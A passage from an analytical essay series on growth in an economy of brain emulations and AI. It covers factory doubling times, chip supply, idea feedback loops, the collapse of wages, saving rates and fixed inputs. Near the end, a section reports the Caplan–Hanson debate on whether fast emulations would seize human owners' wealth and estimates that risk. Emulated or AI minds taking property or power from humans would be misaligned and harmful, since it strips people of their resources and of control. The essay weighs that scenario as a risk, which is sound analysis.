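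Their second method is to estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An average American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. That is too short for a doubling time, because today's price includes only a small part of the cost of the robot factory. If robots doubled every year, a firm that normally spreads the cost of a factory over ten years would have to recover it in one, and would have to build new factories in a fraction of the usual time. With these corrections, they put the doubling time at one to two years, and at about a year or less once AI did the planning as well.

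The manufacturing comparison counts only the factories' own equipment. The mines and power plants that supply them must also expand, and according to the input-output tables, these take longer. Forethought also expects the first doublings in the real world to take "a few years", which is closer to Part 2 than to the headline figure.

The two sets of estimates are not independent. Forethought credits Constantin Arnscheidt and Damon Binder with suggesting the comparison of factory output with factory capital, and Arnscheidt also did early work on the project that led to *The AI Industrial Explosion*. The agreement between the estimates shows that the arithmetic holds up with more detailed data, but it adds little evidence about the assumptions they share, especially that machines could do every job from the mine to the finished factory.

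### Hanson's estimate of a month

Hanson's *The Age of Em* estimates a much shorter doubling time, about a month, based partly on how long present-day factories take to make their own mass in products. But a factory can duplicate itself much faster than the economy around it can double. In the two-good economy, a plant that builds machines makes as many as it contains in six months, but the whole economy takes 15 months to double, because two-thirds of the machines have to make steel and some wear out. A real factory depends on a much longer chain of suppliers. Mass is also an uneven measure, since a tonne of computer chips takes far more equipment to make than a tonne of steel beams.

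An economy that doubled every month would grow at 832 per cent a year. That is about ten times the rate for American industry running round the clock with free labour, six times the rate with no stops at all, and more than four times the highest figure in Part 3. Construction delays make the gap wider. If new equipment took an average of two months to start work, the economy would be four times as large by then, so the machines starting work each month would come from an economy a quarter of the size. To keep doubling monthly, equipment would have to produce about 33 times its own value in new equipment each year (8.32 × 4). American industry running with no stops could produce about 1.4 times, after replacing what wears out.

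A doubling time of a month could still be physically possible. Forethought points out that rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days, and both are complex and reproduce from raw materials. Smaller machines also tend to work faster. But an economy that grew this fast would need production technology that nobody has, so Hanson's figure requires a great deal of invention as well as plentiful workers. Emulations might eventually develop that technology, but they would have to do it while the economy was still growing at the slower pace.

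### Computing and the supply of chips

The series assumes that AI does a person's work with 10^15 operations per second, so one modern chip could do the thinking for nearly four people. An emulation would need about 20,000 chips, or 75,000 times as much computing as the series assumes. In djbinder's figures, a server rents for about $140,000 a year and replaces 130 people who each earn $70,000, so the rent is about $1,100 per worker. The computing needed per worker could therefore rise about 65-fold before the rent equalled the wage. An emulation would need more than a thousand times as much computing as that limit allows.

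Hardware prices would have to halve about ten times before an emulation cost no more than a person, as in the earlier calculation of when copying pays, and about six more times to match the cost assumed in the series. At Hanson's rate of one halving every two years, all 16 halvings would take about 32 years. Computing would reach the cost in the tenfold column, where the economy grows by 46 per cent, after about 13 halvings, or 26 years. The rates in the series therefore describe a fairly late stage of an emulation economy and are upper limits before then.

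The same difference matters in a dispute over whether chip factories would slow everything else down. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes a loop in which robots mine materials and build and run chip factories, and the extra chips run more AI, which designs better robots. It treats delays in such loops as a reason to expect a less sudden change.

A reader of Part 1 objected that doubling the output of the most advanced chips every year, with present technology, might be harder than expanding anything else. Chip-making is extremely complex and has long lead times, and no one knows whether much higher spending could make up for that. The reader thought a chip shortage might appear only after several doublings. djbinder replied that chips are too small a part of the capital stock to be the limit, and that firms could make up for long lead times by producing more. But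 djbinder had not studied the question in detail and conceded that the problem might not show up in the industry tables.

The 398 industries share only about 70 ratios of equipment to output, so a chip factory counts as needing no more equipment per dollar of output than the rest of its broader industry. Part 3 of the series partly corrects this by giving each industry its own delays, including the time to get a new chip factory working properly and about 90 days to process a wafer of advanced chips. The fast-automation case shortens these delays. The overall rate was 68 per cent, compared with 63 per cent using the simpler delays in Part 1. This is reasonable evidence that chips would not be the main limit if software needs as little computing as the series assumes.

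If each emulation needed 65 times the computing that the series assumes, and so cost about as much as a person, data centres would take up about a quarter of the growing economy's output instead of 0.5 per cent. Chips make up about half of what goes into a data centre, so the economy could not then grow much faster than its chip factories. A small industry can start extra factories early with money from the rest of the economy, but a large one has to pay for them mostly out of its own output.

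Long lead times would then largely determine how fast the industry could grow. Suppose a chip factory and its suppliers produce new capital equal to their own value every year, but each new factory takes an average of two years to start production. Ignoring wear, the industry grows at 43 per cent a year. If the factories became ten times as productive, growth would rise only to 110 per cent, because new factories would still take two years to start production. Sales of AI computing power have recently grown 2.5-fold a year, but this does not show that chip makers can avoid the delay, since some of the growth came from better chip designs and from factories that switched from other products.

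## Whether more minds would make growth keep accelerating

The rates in the previous section assume that engineers use existing methods or slight adaptations of them. Much faster growth would require inventions, which emulated workers could also produce. If their ideas raised output, and the extra output paid for more copies who had more ideas, growth might keep speeding up instead of settling at a steady rate.

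### More people, more ideas

A machine can serve only one factory at a time, but any number of factories can use the same design. The economist Paul Romer made this difference central to growth theory in 1990, and *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a report for the funder now called Coefficient Giving, builds on it. A society that doubled its factories and workers and also improved its technology would more than double its output.

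Karnofsky illustrates the resulting loop with two people who have two units of food. Each has an idea that doubles the harvest, so it grows to eight units, enough for eight people. If each of the eight then has an idea that raises the harvest by half, there is food for 205. For most of history, more food allowed more people to survive, and economists who model this loop find that growth should accelerate. The economist Michael Kremer found some evidence for this. Among five regions cut off from one another about 10,000 years ago, those with more people at the start had more advanced technology by 1500, although five regions are a small sample.

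Davidson dates the break in the loop to about 1880. From then on, people in the richest countries had fewer children as their incomes rose, so extra output made them richer without increasing the population. The number of researchers still grew, mostly because a larger share of people went into research. Davidson cites an estimate by the economists John Fernald and Charles Jones that this rising share accounted for 58 per cent of American growth since 1950, and better education for another 20 per cent. Neither the share of people in research nor the level of education can rise forever, and the United Nations expects population growth to slow, so Davidson thinks growth without advanced AI would probably slow too.

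Emulations would repair the loop at the point where it broke, since people could again turn output into more minds.

### How much harder ideas get

A growing number of researchers does not guarantee faster progress, because the easiest discoveries tend to come first. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), using about 80 years of American data. In the form Davidson uses, their estimate is

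growth rate of technology = constant × research effort / *A*^3.1

where *A* is the level of technology. Each time technology doubles, the next one per cent improvement takes about 8.6 times as much research (2^3.1).

For technology to grow at a steady rate, research effort has to grow 3.1 times as fast. Equivalently, one per cent more research effort eventually raises technology by about 0.32 per cent (1/3.1), a figure called the return to research. Permanently doubling the number of researchers would eventually make technology about 25 per cent better than it would otherwise have been.

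In the full version of Karnofsky's example, a hundred people turn every 10 units of output into one more person and have enough ideas to raise productivity by 5 per cent in the first year. If new people have ideas at the same rate and ideas never get harder to find, output grows by about 16 per cent in the first year and by about 145 per cent a year after fifteen years. If ideas do get harder to find, as the 3.1 in the formula implies, growth starts at the same rate but reaches only about 24 per cent a year after fifteen years. It still accelerates, but slowly enough that people might take a while to notice.

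Karnofsky acknowledges that population has to grow faster than ideas get harder to find. But his statement that a copying machine could make the economy double "every year or month" is a loose extrapolation from past accelerations in growth, not a calculation based on that condition.

### The condition for accelerating growth

Suppose that machines and emulated workers both increase by *g* per cent in a year, and that a constant share of the emulations does research. Let *F* be the output share of fixed factors, such as land, and *r* the return to research. The extra machines and workers raise output by (1 − *F*) × *g*. In the long run, the extra researchers raise technology, and therefore output, by another *r* × *g*. Together,

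growth of output = *g* × (1 + *r* − *F*)

Growth accelerates if the return to research, *r*, is larger than the output share of fixed factors, *F*. Output then grows faster than the machines and workers that produce it, so the same saving rate pays for a larger percentage increase in them each year. If *r* is smaller than *F*, that percentage increase shrinks each year and growth slows down.

With *r* at 0.32, growth accelerates if fixed factors have an output share below 0.32, that is, if the inputs people can expand have a combined share above 0.68. Erdil and Besiroglu give the same threshold. They point out that the combined share is one under the usual assumption that doubling all inputs doubles output, so it could be well below that and growth would still accelerate.

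The exponents on machines and emulations in Hanson's 2001 model sum to 0.77, which leaves 0.23 for inputs such as land and ore. A 10 per cent increase in machines and emulations therefore raises output by 7.7 per cent. If technology responded to research, instead of improving by a fixed 1 per cent a year, it would add another 3.2, for a total of 10.9. Growth would then accelerate, because output would rise by more than the 10 per cent increase in machines and emulations. Growth can also accelerate in Hanson's own variant with learning by doing. The margin above 10 per cent is small, though, and the 0.23 is a deliberately cautious assumption that he did not derive from the amount of land or ore an emulation economy would need.

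The threshold also depends on what research requires. In a version of Kremer's model that Davidson works through, with only people, land and technology, the share of people has to exceed about two-thirds. That model counts only minds as research effort. In another of Davidson's examples, research uses inputs in the same proportions as the rest of the economy, so inputs that are scarce in production are also scarce in research. The inputs that people can expand then need a share above 0.75. Hanson's 0.77 is above both thresholds, but only slightly above the second.

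Emulations would not have to do every job for the accumulable share to reach 0.75. With the exponents used earlier, machines have a share of 0.4 and labour 0.6. If emulations took over jobs that earn 58 per cent of all wages, in research as well as production, the accumulable share would be 0.75 (0.4 + 0.58 × 0.6). This assumes that firms can keep substituting cheap inputs for scarce ones, which many economists doubt.

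Copying researchers alone would not keep growth accelerating. Suppose emulations did all the research while people did all the other work, perhaps because robot bodies were poor. Labour in production would still be a fixed factor with a share of 0.6, well above the return of 0.32. Growth would rise for a time as research effort jumped, then fall back. Davidson replies that so much research would probably find ways to automate the remaining jobs too. That seems plausible for emulations, since one that can do research can also do most office work, and the rest would mainly need better robots.

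### Why growth stopped accelerating

The same condition may explain the steady growth of the past century. People could increase the number of machines but not the number of workers, so labour's share of 0.6 was in effect fixed. A return of 0.32 is too small to offset that.

Growth may instead have stopped accelerating because ideas became much harder to find in the twentieth century, in which case copying minds might not bring acceleration back. Davidson tests this by changing the models' assumptions one at a time. When more output leads to more people, growth accelerates even with Bloom and colleagues' pessimistic estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find. When population grows independently of output, growth is steady across a wide range of estimates, including much more optimistic ones. Davidson concludes that the fall in births was probably decisive, but accepts that nobody can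 be sure.

Steady modern growth also limits how large the return to research could be. If it were above 0.6, investment in machines and research would have been enough to make growth accelerate. This rules out the return of about 1.25 implied by a model that the researcher David Roodman fitted to output since 10,000 BC. Davidson suggests that such estimates might include the effects of one-off changes, such as better institutions.

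Erdil and Besiroglu think this kind of growth theory explains past growth fairly well, but they give some weight to economists who treat institutions as more fundamental than population. On that view, a trillion emulations living under bad laws might invent very little.

### How quickly growth would speed up

If the condition is met, growth will accelerate, but perhaps very slowly. The table starts from an economy that doubles once a year, about the rate that *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds possible with present methods. The table uses the formulas above and assumes that the saving rate and the share of emulations in research stay constant.

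| Output share of fixed factors | Doublings of output before growth is twice as fast | Time this takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4 years |
| 0.1 | 7 | 5 years |
| 0.23 | 16 | 11 years |
| 0.3 | 67 | 48 years |

With no fixed factors, output would be about 35 times as large by the time it was doubling every six months. With Hanson's value of 0.23, it would be over 50,000 times as large.

Hanson's doubling time of a month would take much longer to reach. Without any fixed factors, the economy would take nearly seven years to speed up from one doubling a year to one a month, and output would be about 340,000 times its original size by then. With a fixed share of 0.23, this would take about 21 years and 56 doublings. The economy would run out of land, energy or materials long before the 56th. The ideas loop therefore does little to support a doubling time of a month near the start of an emulation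 economy. It could support one later if few important inputs are fixed.

Critics also find it absurd that, in these models, output becomes infinite after a finite time if growth keeps accelerating in this way. Davidson replies that a model can be useful up to the point where physical limits apply, and that growth could stay fast even after it stopped accelerating. If technology reached its maximum and machines could do all the work, output would still grow in proportion to investment, at whatever high rate the economy had reached.

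Davidson puts the chance of growth above 30 per cent a year at more than one in three if machines can replace workers at low cost. Without assuming this, Davidson estimates the chance this century at more than 10 per cent in the main text but about 30 per cent in an appendix. These figures are personal judgements rather than model results.

### The loop inside computing

The return of 0.32 is an average over the whole American economy, and some industries have much higher returns. Davidson cites estimates that imply a return of about 5 for computer hardware (from Bloom and colleagues) and nearly 7 for machine-learning software (from Tamay Besiroglu). Both figures assume that doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress.

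If researchers run on computers and computing research has a return above one, the number of minds could accelerate without any increase in spending. One per cent more research would make computing more than one per cent cheaper, so the same budget would pay for more than one per cent more researchers, who would make computing cheaper still. Davidson therefore argues that research on computers could start an acceleration even if returns elsewhere were too low.

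Hanson's model takes the fall in hardware prices as given, and most of its growth comes from that fall. Emulated engineers could make prices fall faster. But the argument is weaker for emulations in particular, because they need mostly memory. On the trends given earlier, a dollar buys only 9 per cent more memory each year, compared with 41 per cent more arithmetic. If research on both had grown equally fast, the return for memory would be about a quarter of the return for arithmetic, or 1.25. This calculation is too rough to establish whether the return for memory is above or below one.

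The software estimate applies even less well to emulations. Programmers improve machine-learning software by changing how it works, but an emulation has to keep working like one particular brain. Emulation software could improve if researchers found that a simpler cell model was good enough. That gain might be enormous, but it could happen only once.

Even with cheap minds, the economy could grow only as fast as its factories could reproduce themselves. The computing loop could bring an emulation economy to that limit sooner. To raise that limit, emulations would have to improve mines, steelworks and building methods, where the return to research is probably closer to the average than to the return for computers.

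### Years of thought in a day

Emulated researchers could think faster than human brains allow, an advantage that a larger human population would not have. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, the sequel to "The Duplicator", Karnofsky expects people who exist as software to have a more dramatic effect than copying alone, partly because they might run thousands or millions of times faster than humans. At a thousand times human speed, an emulation would live through about 2.7 years in a day.

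Running emulated workers faster adds little for ordinary work, because it costs about as much as running extra copies, but it may help more in research. Hanson says that where people have measured it, progress rises roughly with the square root of the number of researchers, so ten times as many researchers make about 3.2 times the progress. This is probably partly because people working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts and cannot build on results that do not exist yet. A team running ten times as fast would avoid both problems, because each step could still follow the last.

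If the square root applies to the number of researchers but not to their speed, a return of 0.32 from adding researchers would become 0.64 from speeding them up, well above every fixed share in the table. The higher return would last only while emulations could keep getting faster, and present chips could probably run them at about five times human speed.

Faster researchers would not make experiments run faster. Suppose a new drug takes two years of thought and two years of trials. At a thousand times human speed, the thinking takes about 18 hours, but the trials still take two years, so the whole project goes only twice as fast. Cells would grow and metals would corrode no faster than before, and a new kind of mine or factory would still have to be built before anyone could learn from it.

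Waiting for tests holds technology back more the faster the economy grows. If every idea needed a two-year test, an economy that doubled its output and its researchers every 18 months would be using ideas from when it had about 40 per cent as many researchers. With a return of 0.32, its technology would be about a quarter worse than if tests were instant. In an economy that doubled every month, the same delay would span 24 doublings and make technology about 200 times worse than with instant tests.

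Researchers could work around some of the delay by running many experiments at once, or by using their extra thinking time to choose better experiments and replace others with simulations. Hanson expects that fields which depend only moderately on physical processes would slow down only modestly, because they could spend more on everything else. Fields that need hardly any experiments, such as mathematics and software, would gain the most from fast researchers. But Hanson notes that pure mathematics contributes only a small part of innovation, so faster progress there might not do much for growth.

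### Hanson's case for inputs

Hanson expects much of the early emulation economy's growth to come from adding workers and machines. He does not rely on a feedback loop in which growth produces more ideas and those ideas produce more growth, and he doubts that a large increase in researchers would add as much as people imagine.

In the model behind the table, as in Hanson's account, most growth comes from adding workers and machines. Once the economy has been accelerating for some time, better technology accounts for about a fifth of growth with a return of 0.32 and no fixed factors, and a little over a quarter with a fixed share of 0.23. But the growth rate rises only because technology improves, since without new ideas growth would be steady at best. Someone could therefore accept Hanson's description of the early years and still expect acceleration later.

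Hanson gives several reasons to think research has low returns. Most innovation comes from outside formal research, such as from people improving how they do their jobs. Doubling the number of researchers in a field may double the papers without doubling the useful progress. He also argues that if progress rose in proportion to the number of researchers, countries that spend more on research should grow noticeably faster, and they do not appear to.

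The comparison between countries is the weakest of these. Ideas cross borders, and Davidson quotes Charles Jones as saying that Belgium's growth does not come mainly from ideas invented by Belgians. A country could do very little research and still grow quickly by using ideas from abroad, so its growth is weak evidence of what would happen if the whole world did more research.

Hanson's point about informal innovation is a bigger problem for the estimate of 0.32, which assumes that all technological progress comes from research. If workers in factories and offices produced half of that progress, the return to formal research would be about 0.16, below Hanson's fixed share of 0.23. But an emulation economy would also have more of these workers, and they would have ideas too. The loop would then depend on the total number of minds at work and would not necessarily be weaker.

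The last difficulty is that firms would want to copy the best scientists. Karnofsky imagines copies of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for the gene-editing method CRISPR, working in physics, chemistry and computer science as well as biology. Hanson doubts that this would help as much as it seems. Some researchers publish many times more than others partly because they were lucky and chose a productive subject, and a copy sent to another field would not keep those advantages.

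The first emulated researchers would be too few to matter much. The world's AI chips could hold 2,000 emulations. If all of them did research at five times human speed for 96 hours a week, they would match roughly 24,000 human researchers, and the world already employs millions.

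## Wages, saving and who receives the output

The growth models assume that firms keep making copies as long as each new one pays for itself. But an emulation would behave like a person and could refuse to be copied. Hanson argued in 1994 that enough of them would agree, and that wages would then fall while total output rose. The owners of machines and land would receive most of the extra output, and growth would depend on how much of it they reinvested.

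### Why a few willing emulations would be enough

Hanson imagines an emulated contract lawyer who does not mind whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to lend the money for a copy. The original would keep her job, her possessions and her spouse, while the copy would start from scratch. Hanson thinks she might agree if the copy could earn enough to repay the loan for its hardware and still have a life worth living.

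Suppose the hardware for one copy costs $100,000. On the earlier figures, interest and falling hardware prices cost $40,000 a year, and the copy adds $260,000 a year to output because its hardware does the work of 2.4 people. If the lawyer thinks a copy needs $10,000 a year for electricity, space and everything else, she will approve more copies until competition cuts the yearly wage to $50,000. A second lawyer whose copies need only $2,000 would push the wage down to $42,000. A human lawyer working a normal week would then earn about $17,500 a year.

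Wages would fall even if most people refused to be copied, because copies of the few who agreed could fill every job. Hanson's argument requires only enough willing people that they cannot collude to keep wages high. Many human lawyers would lose their jobs even as the total number of lawyers, including emulations, rose, and a large share of all lawyers could be copies of one person. Hanson expected cleaners to keep their jobs longer than programmers, since early emulations might lack good bodies.

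Hanson expected wages to fall quickly, but how quickly they fall depends on the supply of hardware. With the earlier production function and a fixed stock of machines, the workforce would have to become about 95 times as large to lower the wage from $260,000 to $42,000. Chip makers would probably need years to supply hardware for that many copies. Until then, buyers would bid up the price of chips, and chip makers would receive much of the difference between what a copy produced and what it needed to live on.

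### What could keep wages up

Wages would stop falling if no capable person thought it worth making copies at the going rate. Hanson accepts that few of today's people who would make productive emulations would work for a bare living. He expects copying to change this, because the people who accept the lowest wages would have the most copies, and each copy would share the original's values. Lenders would also seek out these people because they would be the most likely to repay.

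This argument is weaker while hardware is expensive. In the example, an employer would need two copies of a worker who was half as productive to match one better worker, and would pay $84,000 a year for the two. The better worker could charge almost as much and keep up to $44,000 after paying for hardware. So firms would at first compete for the most able workers, and willingness to live on little would matter more once hardware cost less than a worker's other needs.

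Hanson's other limit is subsistence. If a worker lived more poorly than this, its productivity would fall so much that it could not afford even that poorer life. Subsistence for an emulation could be very low. In a 2016 comment on Econlib, Hanson listed an emulation's needs as computers, energy, cooling, structures and communication.

Copies of one person might also agree to limit their numbers. Hanson suggests that a family of copies with expensive training might do this to recover the cost, as software firms do. In the extreme case where one family supplies all labour, with the earlier production function and a fixed stock of machines, the family would earn the most by setting the wage at 1.67 times the cost of running a copy (1 / 0.6). There would then be 28 per cent as many copies as under competition. Wages would still fall as hardware became cheaper. A family in a trade that customers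 could not do without might charge much more, until a rival family learned the trade.

### Output and income per mind

In Hanson's 2001 model, output grows at 45 per cent a year, while the number of machine workers grows at 80 per cent, doubling about every 10 months. Firms add machine workers until the last one earns only what its hardware costs per year. That cost halves every two years, so the wage does too.

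The table starts when machine workers already do nearly all the work. The last column is for people who own a constant share of capital and whose population grows by 1.5 per cent a year.

| Years later | Total output | Number of minds | Output per mind | Income per human owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 246 | 492 | 50 | 239 |
| 5 | 950 | 5,400 | 18 | 880 |
| 10 | 9,000 | 289,000 | 3 | 7,800 |

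Rising interest rates could make wages start falling later than these figures imply. If rates rose from 5 per cent to 47 per cent, two points above the growth rate as assumed earlier, the yearly cost of a given piece of hardware would double. That would offset one halving of its price and delay the fall in wages by about two years. Wages would fall once interest rates stopped rising.

Human wages would rise before they fell. While machines do only a few jobs, they make people more productive in the rest. In Hanson's four-year example of gradual automation, output per person more than doubles, but his equations imply that the human wage ends about a quarter lower, because people are left with a third as many jobs to do. If people's advantage over machines then stopped growing, their wages would fall by half every two years, possibly to less than a human needs to live on.

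Wages could recover if customers kept paying for human service. In a variant of Hanson's model where such jobs keep a fifth of labour's original exponent in the production function, output grows by 31 per cent a year. People's wages fall by 80 per cent when machines take the other jobs, but then rise with output and regain their old level in a little over five years.

### What human owners would receive

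Hanson argued in 1994 that people who owned capital could become much richer without working if they held a mixture of assets, including shares in firms that lend to emulations, and if a large part of emulations' wages went to repaying those loans. He recommended that people reduce their dependence on wages in advance, for example by exchanging a fraction of their future earnings for shares in investment funds. He also warned that people might choose not to do this and then ask politicians to fix their mistake.

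At an interest rate of 47 per cent, a person could spend $20,000 a year indefinitely from savings of about $43,000, compared with $400,000 at 5 per cent. But this person's wealth would stay the same while the economy doubled every 18 months. To keep a constant share of the economy, as in the table, an owner could spend only about 2 per cent of their wealth each year. Spending $20,000 a year would then require savings of $1 million.

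Most people therefore could not keep up with the economy, but they could still get richer. A person who started with $100,000 and had the same spending would have about $134,000 a year later. A person with no savings and no land would get nothing from the growth and would face falling wages.

Landowners might do best of all. Hanson's exponents leave 0.23 for inputs such as land. If landowners received that share of output as rent, their income would grow by 45 per cent a year without any saving. Rising rents would make life harder for people who owned no land.

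### How saving sets the growth rate

If owners spent part of their income on themselves, the economy would grow more slowly than its self-reproduction rate, the fastest pace at which it could expand by reinvesting everything. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how much more slowly with a standard formula named after the economist Frank Ramsey:

growth rate = (self-reproduction rate − discount rate) / elasticity of marginal utility

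The discount rate measures how much less people value next year's consumption simply because it comes later. The elasticity of marginal utility measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more. At an elasticity of 1, someone who consumes twice as much values another dollar half as much, and at 2, a quarter as much.

The formula comes from comparing the gain and the loss when people put off some consumption for a year. The postponed amount grows at the self-reproduction rate, but each unit is worth less to them when they get it, partly because they are impatient and partly because they will be richer by then. The best plan is to save until the gain and the loss are equal, which happens when the self-reproduction rate equals the discount rate plus the elasticity times the growth rate.

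After allowing for mining costs and construction delays, the self-reproduction rate for plants running round the clock was 59 per cent, which would double output in 14 months. In the series, saving at the Ramsey rate reduces growth to 32 per cent, so output doubles in 2.2 years. The 32 per cent figure assumes a discount rate of 10 per cent and an elasticity of 1.5. The table applies the formula to other values.

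| Elasticity | Discount rate | Growth rate | Doubling time | Share of net output reinvested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 per cent | 58 per cent | 14 months | 98 per cent |
| 1.5 | 10 per cent | 32 per cent | 2.2 years | about 55 per cent |
| 2 | 1 per cent | 29 per cent | 2.4 years | 49 per cent |
| 2 | 10 per cent | 24 per cent | 2.8 years | 42 per cent |
| 1.5 | 30 per cent | 19 per cent | 3.6 years | 33 per cent |

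Estimates of the elasticity mostly lie between 1 and 2. In a survey of more than 200 economists, cited in the series, the most common answer was 1 and the average was 1.35. A discount rate of 10 per cent would be very high in a stable world, but according to the series, people would discount the future heavily if they feared a catastrophe.

The series calls these saving rates moderate, but they mean reinvesting about half of the output left after replacing worn-out equipment. If people reinvested only a fifth, output would take about six years to double. They might well save more than they do now, since the return would be many times higher and most income would go to wealthy owners. But the formula describes one planner making the best choice for everybody, and nobody has seen how ordinary savers behave when investments return 59 per cent a year.

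Competition could push saving up. Suppose two countries start at the same size and could each grow by 80 per cent a year. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first will produce about twice as much after two years. Firms and individuals would face similar pressure to reinvest. Forethought's interview with Damon Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, discusses why competition makes it hard for anyone to hold growth down.

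### Selection for saving

Hanson thinks selection among emulations would have a similar effect. An emulation can turn money directly into copies that share its values, so emulations that invest well would come to hold more of the wealth. Emulations reluctant to make copies would fall behind, and those that made copies just to have more of them would become numerous for a while but end up poorer, because many of the copies would not earn a good return. Over many generations, Hanson expects emulations to spend only on things that help them produce more in the long run, including leisure if it makes them better workers.

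He expects the same pressure to change attitudes to risk. Suppose an emulation can send ten copies into separate ventures, each with a one-in-ten chance of earning twenty times what it cost. On average, this doubles the money, but nine of the copies go bankrupt and lose their hardware. Many people would refuse because they would see this as nine deaths. Others might accept because they would see it as nine people each forgetting an evening, and their descendants would end up with more of the wealth.

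The faster wealth grows, the sooner selection would raise the economy's saving rate. Suppose emulations hold 1 per cent of all wealth and reinvest 90 per cent of their income, while everyone else reinvests half. If wealth returns 59 per cent a year, the emulations would hold as much wealth as everyone else after about 20 years, by which time the others' wealth would have doubled about eight times. Hanson expects the economy to double monthly, in which case eight doublings would take eight months.

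Selection affects saving only among those who own assets. Copies that spent all their wages on living costs and loan repayments would have nothing to reinvest. If humans owned most of the capital, the saving rate would depend on their preferences, although thrifty humans would also come to own a growing share of it.

Fast emulations would also have less reason to save. Hanson noted in 1994 that interest rates would seem lower to them, because more subjective time would pass before the interest was paid. An emulation that discounted the future by 1 per cent per subjective year would discount it by 5 per cent per calendar year at five times human speed. At a thousand times human speed, the rate would be 1,000 per cent per calendar year, far above any self-reproduction rate estimated earlier, so the emulation would spend its wealth instead of investing it. Very fast emulations would invest much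 only if selection made them extraordinarily patient.

### Who would buy it all?

If wages collapse, it is unclear who could buy the extra output. Martin Ford, who wrote the automation book *The Lights in the Tunnel*, raised this objection to the 2001 model in *Why I Think Robin Hanson Is Wrong* (2009). He argued that the economy could not sustain consumption unless most people received an extra income paid for by taxes. He doubted that cheap goods would be enough, because many low-paid workers would struggle to pay for housing and health care even if everything at Wal-Mart were free.

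In *Take Both Econ, Tech Seriously*, Hanson replied that producers could make what the rich want. High inequality might be unjust or politically dangerous, but he did not think it would make the economy collapse, and he saw no reason why innovation should be slower in luxury products than in mass-market ones. Ford held that only people buy final products, that whatever a machine buys goes towards making something a person will buy, and that firms invest only when they expect customers.

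Hanson has the stronger argument in this exchange about growth. All the money buyers pay for output becomes somebody's income, as wages, interest, rent or profit. If less of it goes to wages, more goes to owners, and firms can still sell everything as long as owners spend or invest the difference. In the 2001 model, growth of 45 per cent a year requires investing about 74 per cent of output, so most sales would be equipment sold to firms. In the earlier example with two goods, the steelmakers buy machines and the machine builders buy steel, and the economy doubles every 15 months without any sales to households.

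Ford is right that owners need a reason to keep investing, such as later consumption or the power or status that wealth brings. Without one, they would invest less and growth would slow. The Ramsey formula covers this case, since people who soon have enough have a high elasticity. Ford's objection is more serious in the short run, because workers might cut their spending before owners found enough to invest in. That could cause a slump, which none of these long-run models allows for.

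In June 2016 a reader of Econlib asked what emulations would produce, and why. Hanson answered that an emulation economy is a subsistence economy, which mostly produces what its workers need to survive. His answer does not explain why anyone would pay for the output. A few days later the same reader asked why anyone would want ever more emulations, since copies are not a by-product of something people enjoy, as children often are. In Hanson's models, people make more copies because another copy earns the same return as any other investment. Another reader suggested that people would want millions more researchers working on solar power, cancer and artificial organs.

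### Whether human owners would stay rich and safe

In a June 2016 review on Econlib, Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan objected to Hanson's claim that emulations would push humans to the margins. He wrote that humans in Hanson's scenario would be outnumbered but "fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge". In a follow-up, he compared humans to General Motors' shareholders, asking whether anyone pities them for not assembling cars.

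In *Caplan on Age of Em*, a reply on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepts that humans could for a while own most of the emulation economy and direct how it spent any spare resources. He says he used words like "marginalized" because audiences complained that humans would no longer be at the centre of events, even after he explained that they would be rich.

Caplan's other main objection was that emulations might take everything humans owned. In his book, Hanson hoped that emulations would treat humans as workers today treat retirees. Workers do not rob or kill the retired, partly because the same laws and financial institutions protect everyone's property and partly because they have friends and relatives among them. Caplan answered that thousands of years would pass for emulations during one human year. Even if each generation of emulations had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human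 wealth, the chance over a human year would be about 40 per cent.

Hanson replied that he had offered a reasonable hope, not a guarantee, and that he could say little about what would follow the era, which he expected to last a year or two. In 1994 he had made a stronger case for peace. He argued that many groups could seize power if they coordinated, but that revolts are rare where the groups live and trade together. He therefore wanted emulations to live, work and borrow alongside humans, and warned against treating them as property.

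Caplan's 40 per cent yearly risk assumes about 100 generations of emulations in a year, so at 30 subjective years to a generation they would have to run about 3,000 times faster than people. At a thousand times human speed the yearly risk would be 15 per cent, and at five times, roughly what present chips might manage, it would be less than 0.1 per cent. His figure of 0.5 per cent risk per generation is also only an illustration. But high speed would weaken the friendships that Hanson relies on, since an hour's conversation with a human would feel like about six weeks to an emulation running at a thousand times human speed.

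Caplan thought the danger would probably not arise. He expected firms to copy only the most docile people and treat the copies as slaves. In that case, he wrote in a summary on Econlib, humans would stay in charge of business and politics. Hanson replied in *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, that slavery has been rare in history and that docile workers are not especially productive today. He added that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either expect good treatment or die against their will. This dispute matters more for the emulations than for growth, because competition would push even free emulations' pay down towards the cost of running them.

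The risk to owners, however, would slow growth by reducing saving, because people who expect to lose everything have little reason to invest. A 40 per cent yearly chance of losing one's wealth would add about 51 percentage points to the discount rate. With an elasticity of 1.5, an ordinary discount rate of 1 per cent and a self-reproduction rate of 59 per cent, growth would fall to under 5 per cent a year. If human owners believed Caplan's figure, output would therefore take about 15 years to double, unless emulations with wealth of their own invested in their place.

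## What could hold growth down

Even if owners reinvested most of their income, an input that investment cannot expand, such as land, could slow growth. How much it would do so depends mainly on how easily firms could substitute other inputs.

### One scarce input

Let *X* stand for everything that investment can expand, here machines and emulations, and *Z* for an input whose quantity never changes. Economists often combine the two in a constant-elasticity formula:

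*Y* = [(1 − *w*) × *X*^ρ + *w* × *Z*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

σ is the elasticity of substitution and *w* is the weight on the fixed input. If *X*, *Z* and *Y* all start at 1, *w* is also the fixed input's initial share of income.

With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1. If the weight is 0.1 and *Z* stays at 1, the formula becomes

*Y* = 1 / (0.9 / *X* + 0.1)

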